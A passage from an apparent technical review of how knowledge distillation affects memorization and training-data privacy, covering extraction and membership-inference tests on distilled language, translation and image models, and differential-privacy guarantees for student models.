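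In tests with three ordinary passages for every memorized one, the classifier found all the memorized passages, and 99% of the passages it flagged were memorized. But in the full dataset, the student memorized only 706 passages in a million. The classifier's precision on the test mixture implies that it wrongly flags about 0.28% of ordinary passages, or about 2,800 in the full dataset, so only around a fifth of the passages it flags there would be memorized. This hardly matters to a developer who only wants to delete the memorized passages, since deleting all 3,500 flagged passages would remove only 0.35% of the data.

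Borkar and colleagues also removed the passages they had predicted the student would memorize, then trained a new student on the rest with the original teacher. The new student memorized only four passages. They report this as a 99.8% reduction from 1,698, but 1,698 is the number the baseline memorized. The original student memorized 706, so compared with that student the reduction is 99.4%.

It would be useful to know whether the researchers tested the new student on the removed passages, all of which the teacher had still memorized. If the student could not complete them, the teacher's outputs on other text did not pass them on. That would be good evidence that leaving a record out of the transfer set protects it. If the researchers tested only the remaining passages, the result shows that few newly memorized passages took the place of the removed ones.

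Testing the removed passages would also show how many a model can complete without memorizing them. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024) finds that the smallest language models it studies can extend patterns of repetition or counting almost as well as the largest. The student mostly repeats highly compressible text, so some of its 706 passages may follow such patterns.

One of Borkar and colleagues' findings seems to count against this, but the finding is unexplained and so is weak evidence about what kind of text the models memorize. They report that Pythia, OLMo-2 and Qwen-3 models trained on the same data memorized entirely different passages, whereas any capable model should be able to continue an obvious pattern. The OLMo-2 teacher repeated 8.9% of the million passages, so even if it had memorized them at random, we would expect it to repeat about 300 of the 3,327 that the Pythia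 teacher repeated, not zero. The families divide text into tokens differently, so the 50-token test may have covered different stretches of the same pages.

### Translation students that memorized more

Dankers and Raunak found the opposite in machine translation, where students memorized less than their teachers but more than baselines of the same size. They trained the students on the teachers' translations, using five language pairs with between 12 and 48 million sentence pairs each.

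The first measure is how often a model's translation of a training sentence exactly matches the original translation. Students' rates were on average 3.4% higher than the baselines' in relative terms. From English to German, for example, the rate rose from 10.65% to 11.12%. This small increase is weak evidence of memorization, because many short sentences have one obvious translation and the students were better translators than the baselines.

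The second measure, extractive memorization, is more informative. It counts how often a model produces the whole original translation from at most 75% of the source sentence. In one example, the student saw the Polish for "Trinidad and Tobago national team" without the words for football, and still wrote "Trinidad and Tobago national football team". Football is a reasonable guess, so this measure is imperfect too. Dankers and Raunak report these cases as a share of exact matches, which was on average 57% higher for students than for baselines. For English-to-German translation, the number of cases rose from about 12,000 to 22,000.

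The students did this even though they received only 18.4% of the original translations, the ones the teacher had reproduced, while the baselines trained on all of them. Students also memorized text that the teacher had written itself. Given the input "Electrical industry in Dominican", one student completed the country's name in German and added "AmarillasLatinas.net". This web address comes from the end of the full source sentence, and the teacher had copied it into its translation.

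Borkar and colleagues contrast their low inheritance figure with this study, but the two results measure different things. Dankers and Raunak compare the total memorized by students and baselines, not the share of teacher-only examples that students inherit. The studies still disagree when we compare totals:

| | Web text | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| Student's starting point | Pretrained model | Trained from scratch |
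| Targets | Teacher's probabilities, or its text | Teacher's translations |
| Original data given to the student | Whole passages, or the first 50 tokens | Source sentences |
| What counts as memorized | 50 exact tokens after a 50-token prompt | Exact translation from at most 75% of the source |
| Student compared with baseline | 58% less | 57% more |

Hard targets do not explain the disagreement on their own. Borkar and colleagues' hard-distilled student memorized as little as their soft-distilled one, and Singh's hard-distilled students also reproduced fewer responses exactly than models trained directly. But hard targets did increase the number of passages students inherited from the teacher, so they may contribute.

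Overlap between the teacher's and the student's data does not explain the difference either. Students in both studies received inputs from the teacher's training data, but the translation students received less of the original text. If access to that text were the cause, they should have memorized less.

The choice of baseline is also unlikely to be the cause, since both studies use the same kind. But the web-text students were already competent language models, whereas the translation students started from scratch and learned everything from their teachers, including their teachers' habits. Training from scratch doesn't always have this effect, though. In *What do larger image classifiers memorise?*, Lukasik, Nagarajan and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers from scratch and found that distillation reduced counterfactual memorization compared with ordinary training. This was one of the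 earliest results on the question, and it helped create the expectation that distillation suppresses memorization.

Lukasik and colleagues found the largest reduction for examples that larger models memorize more than smaller ones, many of which were ambiguous or mislabelled. Similarly, Dankers and Raunak found that student models rarely reproduced translations the teacher was unsure of and often improved on poor originals. In both studies, as in Borkar and colleagues' entropy measurements, distillation seems to filter out examples that are hard for a small model to fit. The extra memorization in translation must therefore come mainly from examples the teacher is confident about.

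That leaves the task and the measure. In translation, most of the output follows from the source sentence, so a model can get much of the answer right without memorizing anything. The extractive measure looks for cases where the model adds something the source did not contain. A teacher that has learned to add such things puts them into the student's training data, where the surrounding translations are cleaner and more consistent than those the baseline is trained on. This may make the additions easier to learn. When a model continues a web page, what follows from the input and what the model adds are not separated in the same way.

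The translation result also depends on how the teacher generates its translations. In the main experiments, the teacher chose one token at a time. Dankers and Raunak also tried beam search, which keeps several partial translations and picks the best at the end. When the teacher kept two or five candidates, students showed slightly less extractive memorization than the baseline for one of the two language pairs tested, but still showed more for the other, French to German. A small change in procedure can therefore reverse the comparison, and neither study supports a general rule about whether distillation increases or reduces memorization.

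A developer can also change what the teacher passes on. Dankers and Raunak fine-tuned each teacher for 200 steps on translations it already reproduced closely and confidently, then distilled a new student. The students' extractive memorization fell by 24% on average, but the effect varied widely between language pairs. A reduction of that size would offset most of a 57% increase.

### Image generators

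Diffusion models create images by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. Like language models, they can reproduce their training data. Consistency distillation trains a student to create images in one or a few steps by teaching it to predict the same final image from neighbouring points along the teacher's denoising path. Jiang and Zou (2026), in *On the Memorization of Consistency Distillation for Diffusion Models*, find that consistency distillation reduces memorization.

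In one experiment, a generated image counted as memorized if it was less than a third as far from its nearest training image as from the second nearest. With 5,000 training images from CIFAR-10, 5.94% of the teacher's images and 0.02% of the student's met this test. On a learned measure of similarity, which can catch copies that differ slightly in their pixels, the rates were 21.6% and 1.7%. The student's images were of comparable quality, so poor image quality does not explain its lower rates.

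The reduction was less complete when memorization was concentrated in a few images. In one experiment, the researchers repeated 100 CIFAR-10 images five times each in the training data. For the two classes that contained these images, 75% of the teacher's output was memorized, compared with 34% of the student's. With Stable Diffusion, a widely used text-to-image model, the average similarity between generated and training images fell only from 0.36 to 0.34 in one setting, and by a little more in two others.

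Jiang and Zou explain the reduction in memorization with a simplified network in which only the last layer learns. Consistency distillation sends about 99% of this network's positive updates to features that many training images share, and very little to features tied to individual images. This resembles Borkar and colleagues' claim that a student keeps what is general and drops what is hard to fit, but Jiang and Zou's mechanism is specific to consistency distillation. Two other distillation methods also reduced memorization in Jiang and Zou's tests, so their explanation is at best incomplete.

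The main image comparisons are between student and teacher, and do not include a one-step generator trained directly on the images. As the OLMo-2 results show, a student can memorize far less than its teacher mainly because it is a different kind of model. The image student has the same size and design as its teacher, but generating an image in one step may itself make exact copies less likely. It also starts from the teacher's parameters, and so with everything the teacher memorized. Distillation therefore has to remove memorized images, whereas a language-model student has to acquire its teacher's memorized text. The removal may not last, because the student's memorization rose gradually during distillation, though it stayed well below the teacher's for the 500,000 steps of the experiment.

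## How to test whether a student reveals its teacher's training data

A student that repeats none of its teacher's training text can still reveal whose records the teacher trained on. Researchers test for this by trying to infer from the student whether a given record was in the teacher's training set. The result depends heavily on the attack they use and on how they report its success.

In *Membership Privacy for Machine Learning Models Through Knowledge Transfer*, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2019) proposed distillation as a defence against membership inference. They trained a student with the teacher's architecture on the teacher's outputs for separate data. On CIFAR-100, their attack was right 53.7% of the time against the student, compared with 50% for guessing. The student classified 65.3% of test images correctly, while a model with an earlier defence and the same attack accuracy classified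 only 33.6% correctly. Later researchers, using stronger attacks and examining individual records, found much more leakage than these results suggest.

### The likelihood ratio attack

The strongest attacks on students build on the likelihood ratio attack of Carlini and colleagues. Suppose an attacker wants to know whether a classifier trained on a certain photograph of a parrot, labelled "bird". The attacker first trains many shadow models on random samples of similar data, so that about half of them train on the photograph. The attacker then runs every shadow model on the photograph and records its logit for "bird". Models that trained on the photograph usually give higher scores. The attacker fits one normal distribution to their scores and another to the scores of the remaining models. Finally, the attacker obtains the target model's score $s$ and computes

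$$\Lambda = \frac{\mathcal{N}(s;\ \mu_{\text{in}}, \sigma_{\text{in}}^2)}{\mathcal{N}(s;\ \mu_{\text{out}}, \sigma_{\text{out}}^2)}$$

where $\mathcal{N}$ is the height of the normal curve at $s$. If shadow models average 6 with the photograph and 3 without it, both with a standard deviation of 1, a score of 5.5 gives a ratio of $e^3$, or about 20. That score is 20 times as likely from a model that trained on the photograph.

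The attack works better than using a single cut-off for all photographs because it accounts for how easy each one is. Most models might score 5.5 on an ordinary picture of a bird whether or not they trained on it. The ratio would then be close to 1, and the attacker would learn little from the high score.

### Three ways to attack a student

Jagielski and colleagues adapted this attack to distillation in three ways. In the simplest, the transfer attack, the attacker trains only shadow teachers, fits the two distributions to their scores, and applies them to the real student. The attack works better the more similarly students and teachers respond to the record being tested.

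In the end-to-end attack, the attacker repeats the whole distillation process many times. Each shadow teacher labels the transfer set, and a shadow student trains on those labels. The two distributions come from the shadow students, so they account for whatever distillation removes or distorts. The attacker needs to know the inputs in the transfer set to do this.

In the indirect attack, the attacker uses only the teacher's answers to inputs in the transfer set and never queries any model on the record being tested.

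The researchers tested the end-to-end attack on the CIFAR-10 split described earlier, Purchase-100 (shopping records), Texas-100 (hospital records), and a small language model trained on Wikipedia text. Each CIFAR-10 model took under 15 seconds to train, so they could attack more than 1,000 of them and measure how often the attack was right about each image. The standard deviation of these estimates was about 1.5 percentage points.

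Distillation lowered the attack's average success, and some records became much safer. But for many others, attacking the student worked nearly as well as attacking the teacher. For 5% of records, the attack's accuracy fell by under 8 percentage points on CIFAR-10, under 5 on Purchase-100 and under 4 on Texas-100.

These small drops in leakage are hard to interpret on their own, because distillation can't reduce the leakage of a record that the attacker could only guess about when attacking the teacher. More worryingly, the records most exposed by the teacher also tended to be the most exposed by the student, so distillation often fails to protect the people who most need it.

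### Membership from other images

The indirect attack shows how information about a record can reach a student that never receives the record itself. Jagielski and colleagues could tell with 73% accuracy whether the teacher had trained on a photograph of a red parrot from predictions on ten other images. Two of these images showed birds. The other eight belonged to different classes but had similar red colouring, and training on the parrot changed how strongly the teacher associated them with "bird".

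For each image in the transfer set, the attacker computes a likelihood ratio by comparing shadow teachers that trained on the parrot with those that did not, then multiplies the ratios. This did no better than guessing until the researchers used the score for the parrot's label, "bird", whatever the transfer image showed, and kept only the ten images whose average scores differed most between the two groups of shadow teachers.

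Ten weak clues can together raise the chance that the parrot was in the training set from 50% to 72%. This happens if the clues are independent and each answer is 1.1 times as likely when the teacher trained on the parrot as when it didn't. All ten answers together are then $1.1^{10} \approx 2.6$ times as likely.

The parrot is an especially exposed example. The attack also reached 78% accuracy on a yellow car and 74% on a yellow truck, but across CIFAR-10 it identified only about 0.1% of members at a false positive rate of 0.01%. That is about ten times the rate expected by chance, though it leaves most members undetected.

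Attacks on finished students worked better than the indirect attack, even though the students' only information about the teacher's data came from the same answers. This is consistent with the data processing inequality, since anyone who has the teacher's answers can train a student on them and attack that student. Training a student probably combines information from thousands of answers, most of which the indirect attack discards. A developer who publishes the teacher's answers as well as the student should therefore test both.

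### Duplicates and the student's own data

Jagielski and colleagues removed 5,275 duplicates from CIFAR-10 before splitting it. When they put the duplicates back, the indirect attack became more successful against teacher images that had a near copy in the transfer set. The teacher's answer to a near copy is close to its answer to the original, so it carries much of the same evidence of membership. Developers can reduce the risk by removing close matches to the teacher's data from the transfer set, but the parrot example shows that some risk remains.

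An attacker may also be able to tamper with the training data. When the researchers added mislabelled examples to the teacher's data, many target images became easier to identify from the teacher and correspondingly easier to identify from its answers, so distillation gave no special protection against this attack.

It also gave little protection to the student's own data. The researchers considered attackers who knew the exact teacher, those who knew only that it was one of a few models, and those who had to train a substitute teacher on similar data. Even with a substitute, the attack identified about 1% of the student's training images at a false positive rate of 0.1%. If half the images tested were training images, a flagged image would have a 91% chance of being one.

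In self-distillation, the teacher and student train on the same data, and the student often learns from a mixture of the teacher's answers and the original labels. Giving the teacher's answers more weight made the attack slightly more successful, perhaps because the student then reinforced what the teacher had memorized.

### Why averages mislead

The true positive rate at a low false positive rate is a better measure than average accuracy, but it can still hide a serious leak if researchers calculate it over a whole dataset. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) gives the example of a "defence" that outputs 1 if one particular person's record is in the training data and 0 if it is not, and reveals nothing about anyone else. In a test with 50,000 records, this leak can raise the true positive rate by at most 0.002 percentage points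 above the false positive rate. Adding more people to the test makes that increase even smaller, although the one person still has no privacy.

Real models show a milder version of the same problem. The researchers attacked 20,000 classifiers, each trained on a random half of CIFAR-10. Over the whole dataset, the attack identified about 4% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%. For the most exposed image, it succeeded 99.9% of the time. The false positive rate for a single image is the share of models trained without that image for which the attack wrongly classifies it as a member. The most exposed images were mislabelled, ambiguous or unusual, such as a picture of people labelled "truck" and one of a boat on land.

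Training 20,000 models is rarely practical, so Aerni and colleagues use canaries, examples planted in the training data to stand in for the most exposed records. They choose 500 images, give each a random wrong label, and train 64 models, with each canary in half of them. This gives 32,000 guesses about membership, 16,000 of them about non-members, so a false positive rate of 0.1% allows 16 mistakes. Using the 500 most exposed ordinary images instead would give a true positive rate of only 63%, because exposure falls quickly after the first few.

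They tested five defences that have no formal guarantee, two of which use distillation. For all five, the canaries leaked between 2 and more than 50 times as much as ordinary images.

Data-free distillation trains the student only on synthetic images, which a generator produces with the teacher's help. It looked like the most private of the five defences when the researchers averaged over ordinary images. When they tested it with canaries, it was the second least private, and the attack identified 72.2% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The student had received neither the canaries nor their wrong labels. The researchers leave open how the information reached the student, but a synthetic image can carry information about a private record without resembling it, just as most of the informative images for the parrot did not show birds.

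The other distillation defence, SELENA, trains several teachers on overlapping parts of the data. For each record, the student learns only from the answers of teachers that did not train on it. This protects a record if the attacker can learn about it only from the answers to that same record. But a teacher that trained on a mislabelled photograph may give the same wrong label to a near copy, and the student can learn the label from that answer. The attack identified 13.8% of ordinary mislabelled canaries and 52.7% of those with a duplicate. Each duplicate was in the training data only half the time, so about half of these canaries had no copy that could reveal them. When the duplicate was always present, the attack succeeded almost every time.

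Different defences therefore need different canaries. Mislabelled images make poor canaries for a system that learns mainly from unlabelled images, so the researchers used photographs from outside the dataset instead. The attack identified up to 65% of these photographs.

For comparison, the researchers trained a model with clipping and noise, as Abadi and colleagues do, but with so little noise that the formal guarantee was meaningless ($\varepsilon > 10^8$). This model was 91% accurate, and defences with similar accuracy leaked at least 5.5 times as much. The two distillation defences were slightly more accurate, at 92–93%, but leaked far more than the noisy model. These results come from a single dataset, and leakage measured on canaries overstates the risk to a person with an unremarkable record. But a developer who promises privacy to everyone has to consider people with unusual records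 too, such as a patient with a rare illness or a wrong diagnosis.

### Membership tests on language models

Training dozens of large language models just to attack one takes a lot of computation, so researchers often use attacks that need at most one other model for comparison. *Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation* applies seven attacks to six distillation methods. The researchers trained the teacher on half of a set of 11,000 written instructions with responses, and used the other half for distillation. They then tried to distinguish 1,000 of the teacher's training examples from 1,000 that neither model had trained on.

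They report the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the chance that an attack gives a random member a higher score than a random non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The table gives the result of the most successful attack on the largest and smallest students in two model families:

| Method and training | GPT-2, 774M | GPT-2, 124M | OPT, 1.3B | OPT, 0.1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
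| KD: teacher's probabilities on public text | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| SeqKD: text the teacher writes | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| ImitKD: teacher's probabilities on text the student writes | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| GKD: mixture of forward and reverse KL | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| MiniLLM: reverse KL, partly on the student's text | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| DistiLLM: modified reverse KL, partly on the student's text | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.58 |

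The best attack on each family's teacher had an AUC of 0.98, so every student revealed less than its teacher. Smaller students usually revealed less than larger ones, but with SeqKD and GKD, the smallest GPT-2 student was slightly easier to attack than the largest.

In a separate comparison of loss functions, forward KL gave the highest AUC and reverse KL the lowest. This fits the earlier finding that students trained with reverse KL pick up fewer of their teachers' facts. Training on more of the student's own text raised the AUC from 0.69 to 0.76 for the large GPT-2 student and from 0.76 to 0.83 for the large OPT student. MiniLLM combines reverse KL, which lowers the risk, with training on the student's own text, which raises it, so a developer cannot judge a distillation method's risk from its loss or its data alone.

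At low false positive rates, the leakage looks much smaller. The true positive rate for OPT students, averaged over attacks and methods, was about 1.8% at a false positive rate of 1%. An example flagged at those rates would have only about a 65% chance of being a member. But this average includes weak attacks, and none of the seven attacks used shadow models trained with and without each example. The test also had only 1,000 non-members, so a false positive rate of 0.1% would correspond to a single mistake and cannot be measured reliably.

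*Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation* also tested how much of the teacher's training text the students reproduced. According to its introduction, students memorized 11.35% of the samples their teachers memorized, but the detailed results define this figure as the share of samples for which student and teacher reproduced the same *number* of tokens, out of 32. A sample would count if each reproduced three tokens, even though neither had memorized the passage. Without a baseline model, we also cannot tell how many of those tokens a student would have produced anyway, so the figure is not comparable to Borkar and colleagues' count of inherited passages.

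Membership inference and extraction gave opposite rankings of the tasks. Membership was easiest to detect for creative writing, brainstorming and general questions, with AUCs close to 0.90. It was hardest for classification, summarization and questions about a supplied passage, with AUCs below 0.60. But students reproduced the most training text on classification and questions about a supplied passage. One plausible reason is that the prompt largely determines the answer in these tasks, so a model can reproduce it without memorizing anything. A story is harder to reproduce exactly, but training on it can still make its unusual wording detectably more probable. A student that passes an extraction test may still fail a membership test, so a developer needs to run both.

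### When an attack's accuracy is hard to interpret

*On Membership Inference Attacks in Knowledge Distillation* compares 12 existing teacher-student pairs, using up to three attacks on each. Only the ten comparisons mentioned earlier, out of 32, showed a significant difference, and in most of those the teacher leaked less. The paper concludes that teachers protect their training data better, but its design makes this conclusion doubtful.

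The researchers chose the attacks' cut-offs at random, requiring only that each attack label at least 20% of examples as members and at least 20% as non-members. Some attacks were right far less than half the time, including one that was right only 5.9% of the time about DistilBERT, a compressed version of the language model BERT. An attacker could reverse that attack's answers and be right 94.1% of the time, yet the researchers treat low accuracy as a sign of privacy.

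Even the reversed attack might not be detecting membership. The members for BERT came from books, while the non-members came from a collection of instructions published years later. An attack could separate the two by the kind of text alone.

Random cut-offs could also explain the apparent difference in which examples are protected. For one pair of Llama models, the attack succeeded only against the student on 16.3% of the examples, all members, and only against the teacher on 14.4%, all non-members. We would see this pattern if the student's cut-off were looser, so that the attack labeled more examples as members. The study also counts all the teacher's training data as the student's, so it cannot separate leakage inherited through the teacher's outputs from leakage of text the student trained on directly.

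An attack can also fail because it uses the wrong text. *Leaky Students* shows this for on-policy distillation. On one mathematics model, measuring the student's error on the reference answers, which only the teacher had received, gave an AUC of 0.52, barely better than guessing. The researchers then had the student write new solutions and compared the probability it gave each token with the highest probability from any of eight reference models. Only 7% of tokens were more probable under the student than under every reference model, but giving those tokens more weight raised the AUC to 0.92.

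Across all fifteen students, the new attack's average AUC was 0.875, compared with 0.614 for the best existing attack on each student. When the researchers applied existing attacks to the same fresh solutions, the best averaged 0.826, so most of the improvement came from testing text that the student writes. An attack that used only text, without probabilities, still reached an AUC between 0.66 and 0.85. However, the students had trained on the members' questions, so the test does not show how much of the attack's success came from those questions and how much came from the reference answers.

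### Single images and sets of images

In one study of image generators, membership information seemed to disappear in the students. Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Statistics Restore Training Data Auditability in One-step Distilled Diffusion Models*, trained diffusion teachers on half of each of three image datasets, then trained one-step students on 100,000 images made by each teacher. Three established tests often detected whether a teacher had trained on a particular image, but performed close to chance on the students.

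The researchers found that the students' images as a group were still closer to the teacher's training images than to the other half of the dataset. They measured closeness with the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the average similarity within and between two sets:

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \bar{s}_{AA} + \bar{s}_{BB} - 2\,\bar{s}_{AB}$$

Here $\bar{s}_{AA}$ and $\bar{s}_{BB}$ are the average similarities between two random images from the same set, $A$ or $B$, and $\bar{s}_{AB}$ is the average similarity between an image from $A$ and one from $B$. Suppose the average similarity is 0.50 within the student's images, 0.52 within a photographer's portfolio, and 0.49 between the two sets. The squared discrepancy is then 0.50 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.49 = 0.04. If a comparison set has the same internal similarity as the portfolio but an average similarity of 0.48 to the student's images, its squared discrepancy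 is 0.06, so the portfolio is closer to what the student generates.

The test repeats this comparison on many random subsets and counts how often the disputed set is closer. It was right nearly 100% of the time when all of the disputed set came from the training data, and about 92% of the time when only 30% did. With just 600 disputed images and 1,200 comparison images, it was right 83% of the time.

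Pooling helps because many faint signals can add up while random variation averages out. If training on an image shifts its score by a tenth of a standard deviation, the shift is nearly useless for judging that image alone, but over 600 images the average shift is about 2.4 times its standard error.

In *Membership Inference Attack Should Move On to Distributional Statistics*, an earlier version of this work, Li, Ye and colleagues argue that tests of distilled generators should examine sets of examples instead of single ones. Testing sets makes sense for a photographer who wants to know whether a company used a portfolio of hundreds of pictures. It doesn't help a patient whose one scan may have been in the training data, and the researchers acknowledge that their test cannot settle a dispute over a single image.

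The test also needs a comparison set that the model did not train on but that otherwise resembles the disputed set. In the experiments, the two sets were random halves of the same dataset. In a real dispute, a portfolio might be closer than the comparison set to the student's output because the teacher trained on other pictures in the same style. The test could then wrongly indicate that the developer trained on the portfolio.

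The students may still have carried information about individual images, even though the three single-image tests failed. The researchers did not repeat the whole distillation process to train shadow students, or plant canaries. Data-free distillation also kept the original images from the student, and it looked private until Aerni and colleagues tested it with these methods. Their students were classifiers, so the result may not apply to generators, but the same kind of test would be a good way to find out.

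### Why temperature results conflict

Studies disagree about whether a higher temperature makes a student more or less private. They measured different things:

| Study | Where the temperature applied | What the researchers measured | Effect of a higher temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jagielski and colleagues | Teacher's probabilities | Membership in the teacher's data | More leakage |
| Shejwalkar and Houmansadr | Teacher's probabilities | Membership in the teacher's data | Less leakage |
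| Behrens and Zdeborová | Teacher's probabilities | Memorized labels the student never received | More recovered, up to a point |
| Borkar and colleagues | Teacher's probabilities | Exact training text that the student repeats | Less repeated |
| *On Membership Inference Attacks in Knowledge Distillation* | Finished student's scores for selected tokens | Accuracy of membership attacks | Usually lower accuracy |

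Only the first two studies directly contradict each other. Jagielski and colleagues varied the temperature from 0.1 to 4 and attacked each student using shadow students that had gone through the same process. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the attack's true positive rate was about four times as high at temperature 4 as at 0.1, while the students' accuracy hardly changed. They suggest that Shejwalkar and Houmansadr found the reverse because that study used temperatures as high as 10, which made its students less accurate. Such students may reveal less about the teacher's data because they have learned less from the teacher.

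The result may also depend on the choice of attack. A higher temperature shrinks the difference that one record makes to the teacher's probabilities, which can defeat an attack that uses a fixed cut-off, but it doesn't necessarily remove the information. If training on a record changes the gap between two logits by 0.4, a temperature of 4 reduces the change to 0.1, and anyone who has the teacher's probabilities can multiply by 4 to restore it. An attacker can also train shadow students at the same temperature to learn what the smaller difference looks like.

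The results on labels and text are compatible. A higher temperature gives more weight to the wrong answers, which seem to carry much of the information about other records. It also gives less weight to the correct next token, which a student needs to repeat a passage exactly. Raising the temperature can therefore reduce extraction while increasing what the student reveals about records outside its transfer set.

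Changing the finished student's temperature is a different kind of defence because it alters what an attacker observes, not what the student has learned. In *On Membership Inference Attacks in Knowledge Distillation*, it lowered the attack's accuracy in six of nine comparisons. In one, accuracy fell from 51% to 20%, which made the student easier to attack, since an attacker who reversed the answers would be right 80% of the time.

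### A test protocol

A developer who wants to know whether a student protects its teacher's training data could proceed as follows:

1. Decide whose records to test. Remove near copies of the teacher's data from the transfer set if the real system will do so, and leave them in if it will not.
2. Plant about 500 canaries that resemble the records most at risk, such as mislabelled or unusual cases. Choose them to suit the distillation method, and include near duplicates if the real data contain them.
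3. Run the whole process repeatedly, putting each canary in the teacher's data for a random half of the runs. Keep the temperature, loss function and type of output the same as in the real system. With 64 runs there are enough guesses to measure a false positive rate of 0.1%. With 8 runs that rate allows only two mistakes, so 1% is more realistic.
4. Attack each student using the other students as shadow models. For a language model, test text that the student writes as well as the original records. If anyone outside will have access to the teacher's answers, attack those too.
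5. Report the true positive rate for the canaries, alongside the same figure for the teacher and for a model of similar accuracy trained with noise. Run an extraction test separately, with a baseline model of the student's size.
6. Repeat the test with canaries in the transfer set if those inputs are also sensitive. If the dispute is about a whole collection, use a set-level test with a comparison set from the same source.

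## How to give a student a privacy guarantee

A developer can get a provable privacy guarantee for a teacher's data by training the teacher with differential privacy. Every student that learns about those data only through that teacher has the same guarantee. Testing alone cannot guarantee that a student protects the data, since an attack may fail simply by being too weak.

### The post-processing theorem

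*The Complexity of Differential Privacy* (Vadhan, 2017) states the theorem that applying any randomized function $F$ to the output of an $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private procedure $M$ gives a procedure that is also $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private. In distillation, $M$ trains the teacher, and $F$ covers everything that follows: running the teacher on the transfer set, recording its answers and training the student.

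The proof is short. Suppose first that $F$ makes no random choices, and call it $f$. Let $S$ be any set of possible students, and let $f^{-1}(S)$ be the set of teachers that $f$ turns into a student in $S$. Getting a student in $S$ is the same event as getting a teacher in $f^{-1}(S)$, and the teacher's guarantee holds for every set of teachers. For adjacent datasets $d$ and $d'$, therefore,

$$\Pr(f(M(d)) \in S) = \Pr(M(d) \in f^{-1}(S)) \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr(M(d') \in f^{-1}(S)) + \delta = e^{\varepsilon} \Pr(f(M(d')) \in S) + \delta$$

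If $F$ makes random choices, such as the student's starting parameters, the inequality holds for every outcome of those choices, so it also holds on average.

The proof does not depend on the temperature, the number of queries, the student's size or how well the student copies the teacher. If the teacher has a privacy guarantee, a developer can train the student on full soft labels and even publish the teacher.

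The proof requires that $F$ never use the teacher's data again. Mixing some of the original labels into the student's training breaks this condition. Removing near copies of private records from the transfer set is a sensible precaution when the teacher isn't private, but it also breaks the condition, because the contents of the transfer set then depend on the private records. Someone who works out that a certain public photograph is missing can infer that a similar one was probably in the teacher's data. Training several students and keeping the one that does best on the private records breaks the condition too. A developer who wants to do any of these things has to do them privately and include the added privacy loss in the student's guarantee.

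### A separate guarantee for each dataset

A guarantee always belongs to a particular dataset, so the teacher's data and the transfer set need separate accounts. Suppose the two sets have no people in common:

| Teacher's training | Student's training | Guarantee for the teacher's data | Guarantee for the transfer set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private | Ordinary | Yes | No |
| Ordinary | Private | No | Yes |
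| Private | Private | Yes | Yes |

The first row describes the Pythia student for which only the teacher had private training. In the second row, the noise in the student's training hides the effect of any one transfer example, but not the effect of a record in the teacher's data, because that record can change the teacher's answers to all the transfer examples.

If a patient's records are in both datasets, the two values of $\varepsilon$ add up. With a teacher at $\varepsilon = 2$ and a student at $\varepsilon = 3$, that patient has a guarantee of $\varepsilon = 5$. When a developer uses one dataset for both models, this applies to everyone in it, and both models have to be private.

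### What a guarantee allows an attacker to learn

A membership inference attack is a computation on the student, so the post-processing theorem covers it too. The limit on an attack's true positive rate (TPR) at a given false positive rate (FPR) is therefore the same for the student as for the teacher:

$$\text{TPR} \le e^{\varepsilon} \cdot \text{FPR} + \delta$$

At $\varepsilon = 1$ and a false positive rate of 0.1%, an attacker's true positive rate is at most about 0.27% plus $\delta$, even if the attacker has the student's parameters, unlimited computing power and every other record in the dataset.

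The inequality also limits how sure an attacker can be. If the record was equally likely to be in the data or not, and $\delta$ is negligible, the chance that a flagged record is a member is at most $e^\varepsilon/(1+e^\varepsilon)$:

| $\varepsilon$ | Highest true positive rate at a false positive rate of 0.1% | Highest chance that a flagged record is a member |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 52% |
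| 1 | 0.27% | 73% |
| 2 | 0.74% | 88% |
| 4 | 5.5% | 98% |
| 8 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

The same inequality gives a lower limit on $\varepsilon$ when an attack succeeds. An attack on data-free distillation found 72.2% of the canaries at a false positive rate of 0.1%, a ratio of 722. Since $\ln 722 \approx 6.6$, that distillation procedure cannot have a guarantee with a small $\delta$ and an $\varepsilon$ much below 6.6.

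The guarantee covers only what an attacker learns because a person's record was used. Vadhan gives the example of a study showing that smoking correlates with lung cancer. Anyone who knows that you smoke can conclude that you are at higher risk, but they could have done so even if the study had left out your record. A private student can pass on such general facts, and would be of little use otherwise.

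### Clipped gradients and added noise

A developer can make the teacher, the student or both private with DP-SGD, a method from Abadi and colleagues that limits each record's influence during training. They chose this over adding noise to the finished model because nobody has a useful limit on how much one record can change a trained network, and enough noise to cover the worst case would ruin the model.

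Each step takes a random batch of about $L$ examples, clips each gradient $g_i$ (the example's push on the parameters) to a maximum length $C$, and adds noise to the total:

$$\bar g_i = \frac{g_i}{\max(1, \lVert g_i \rVert / C)}, \qquad \tilde g = \frac{1}{L}\Big(\sum_i \bar g_i + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)\Big)$$

Suppose $C = 1$ and $\sigma = 4$. Clipping leaves an ordinary example's gradient of length 0.4 unchanged and shortens a mislabelled example's gradient from length 5 to 1. Removing either example changes the sum by at most 1, and noise with a standard deviation of 4 in every direction largely hides that change. If 600 ordinary examples have gradients that point in the same direction, they contribute 240 in that direction and the noise hardly matters. The model can therefore learn what many records share but very little of what is peculiar to one. *Adversary Instantiation* (2021)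 points out that the post-processing theorem already applies here, because the parameters remain private after being updated with the private noisy gradient.

Each step loses some privacy, and training takes thousands of steps. Abadi and colleagues give an example with $\sigma = 4$, batches of 1% of the data and 10,000 steps, or about 100 passes through the data. The best general rule for adding up the losses gave $\varepsilon \approx 9.34$ at $\delta = 10^{-5}$. Their moments accountant, which uses the exact distribution of the noise, gave 1.26 for the same training run. By the table above, 9.34 means almost no protection and 1.26 is a strong guarantee, although the model is the same.

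### Teachers that vote

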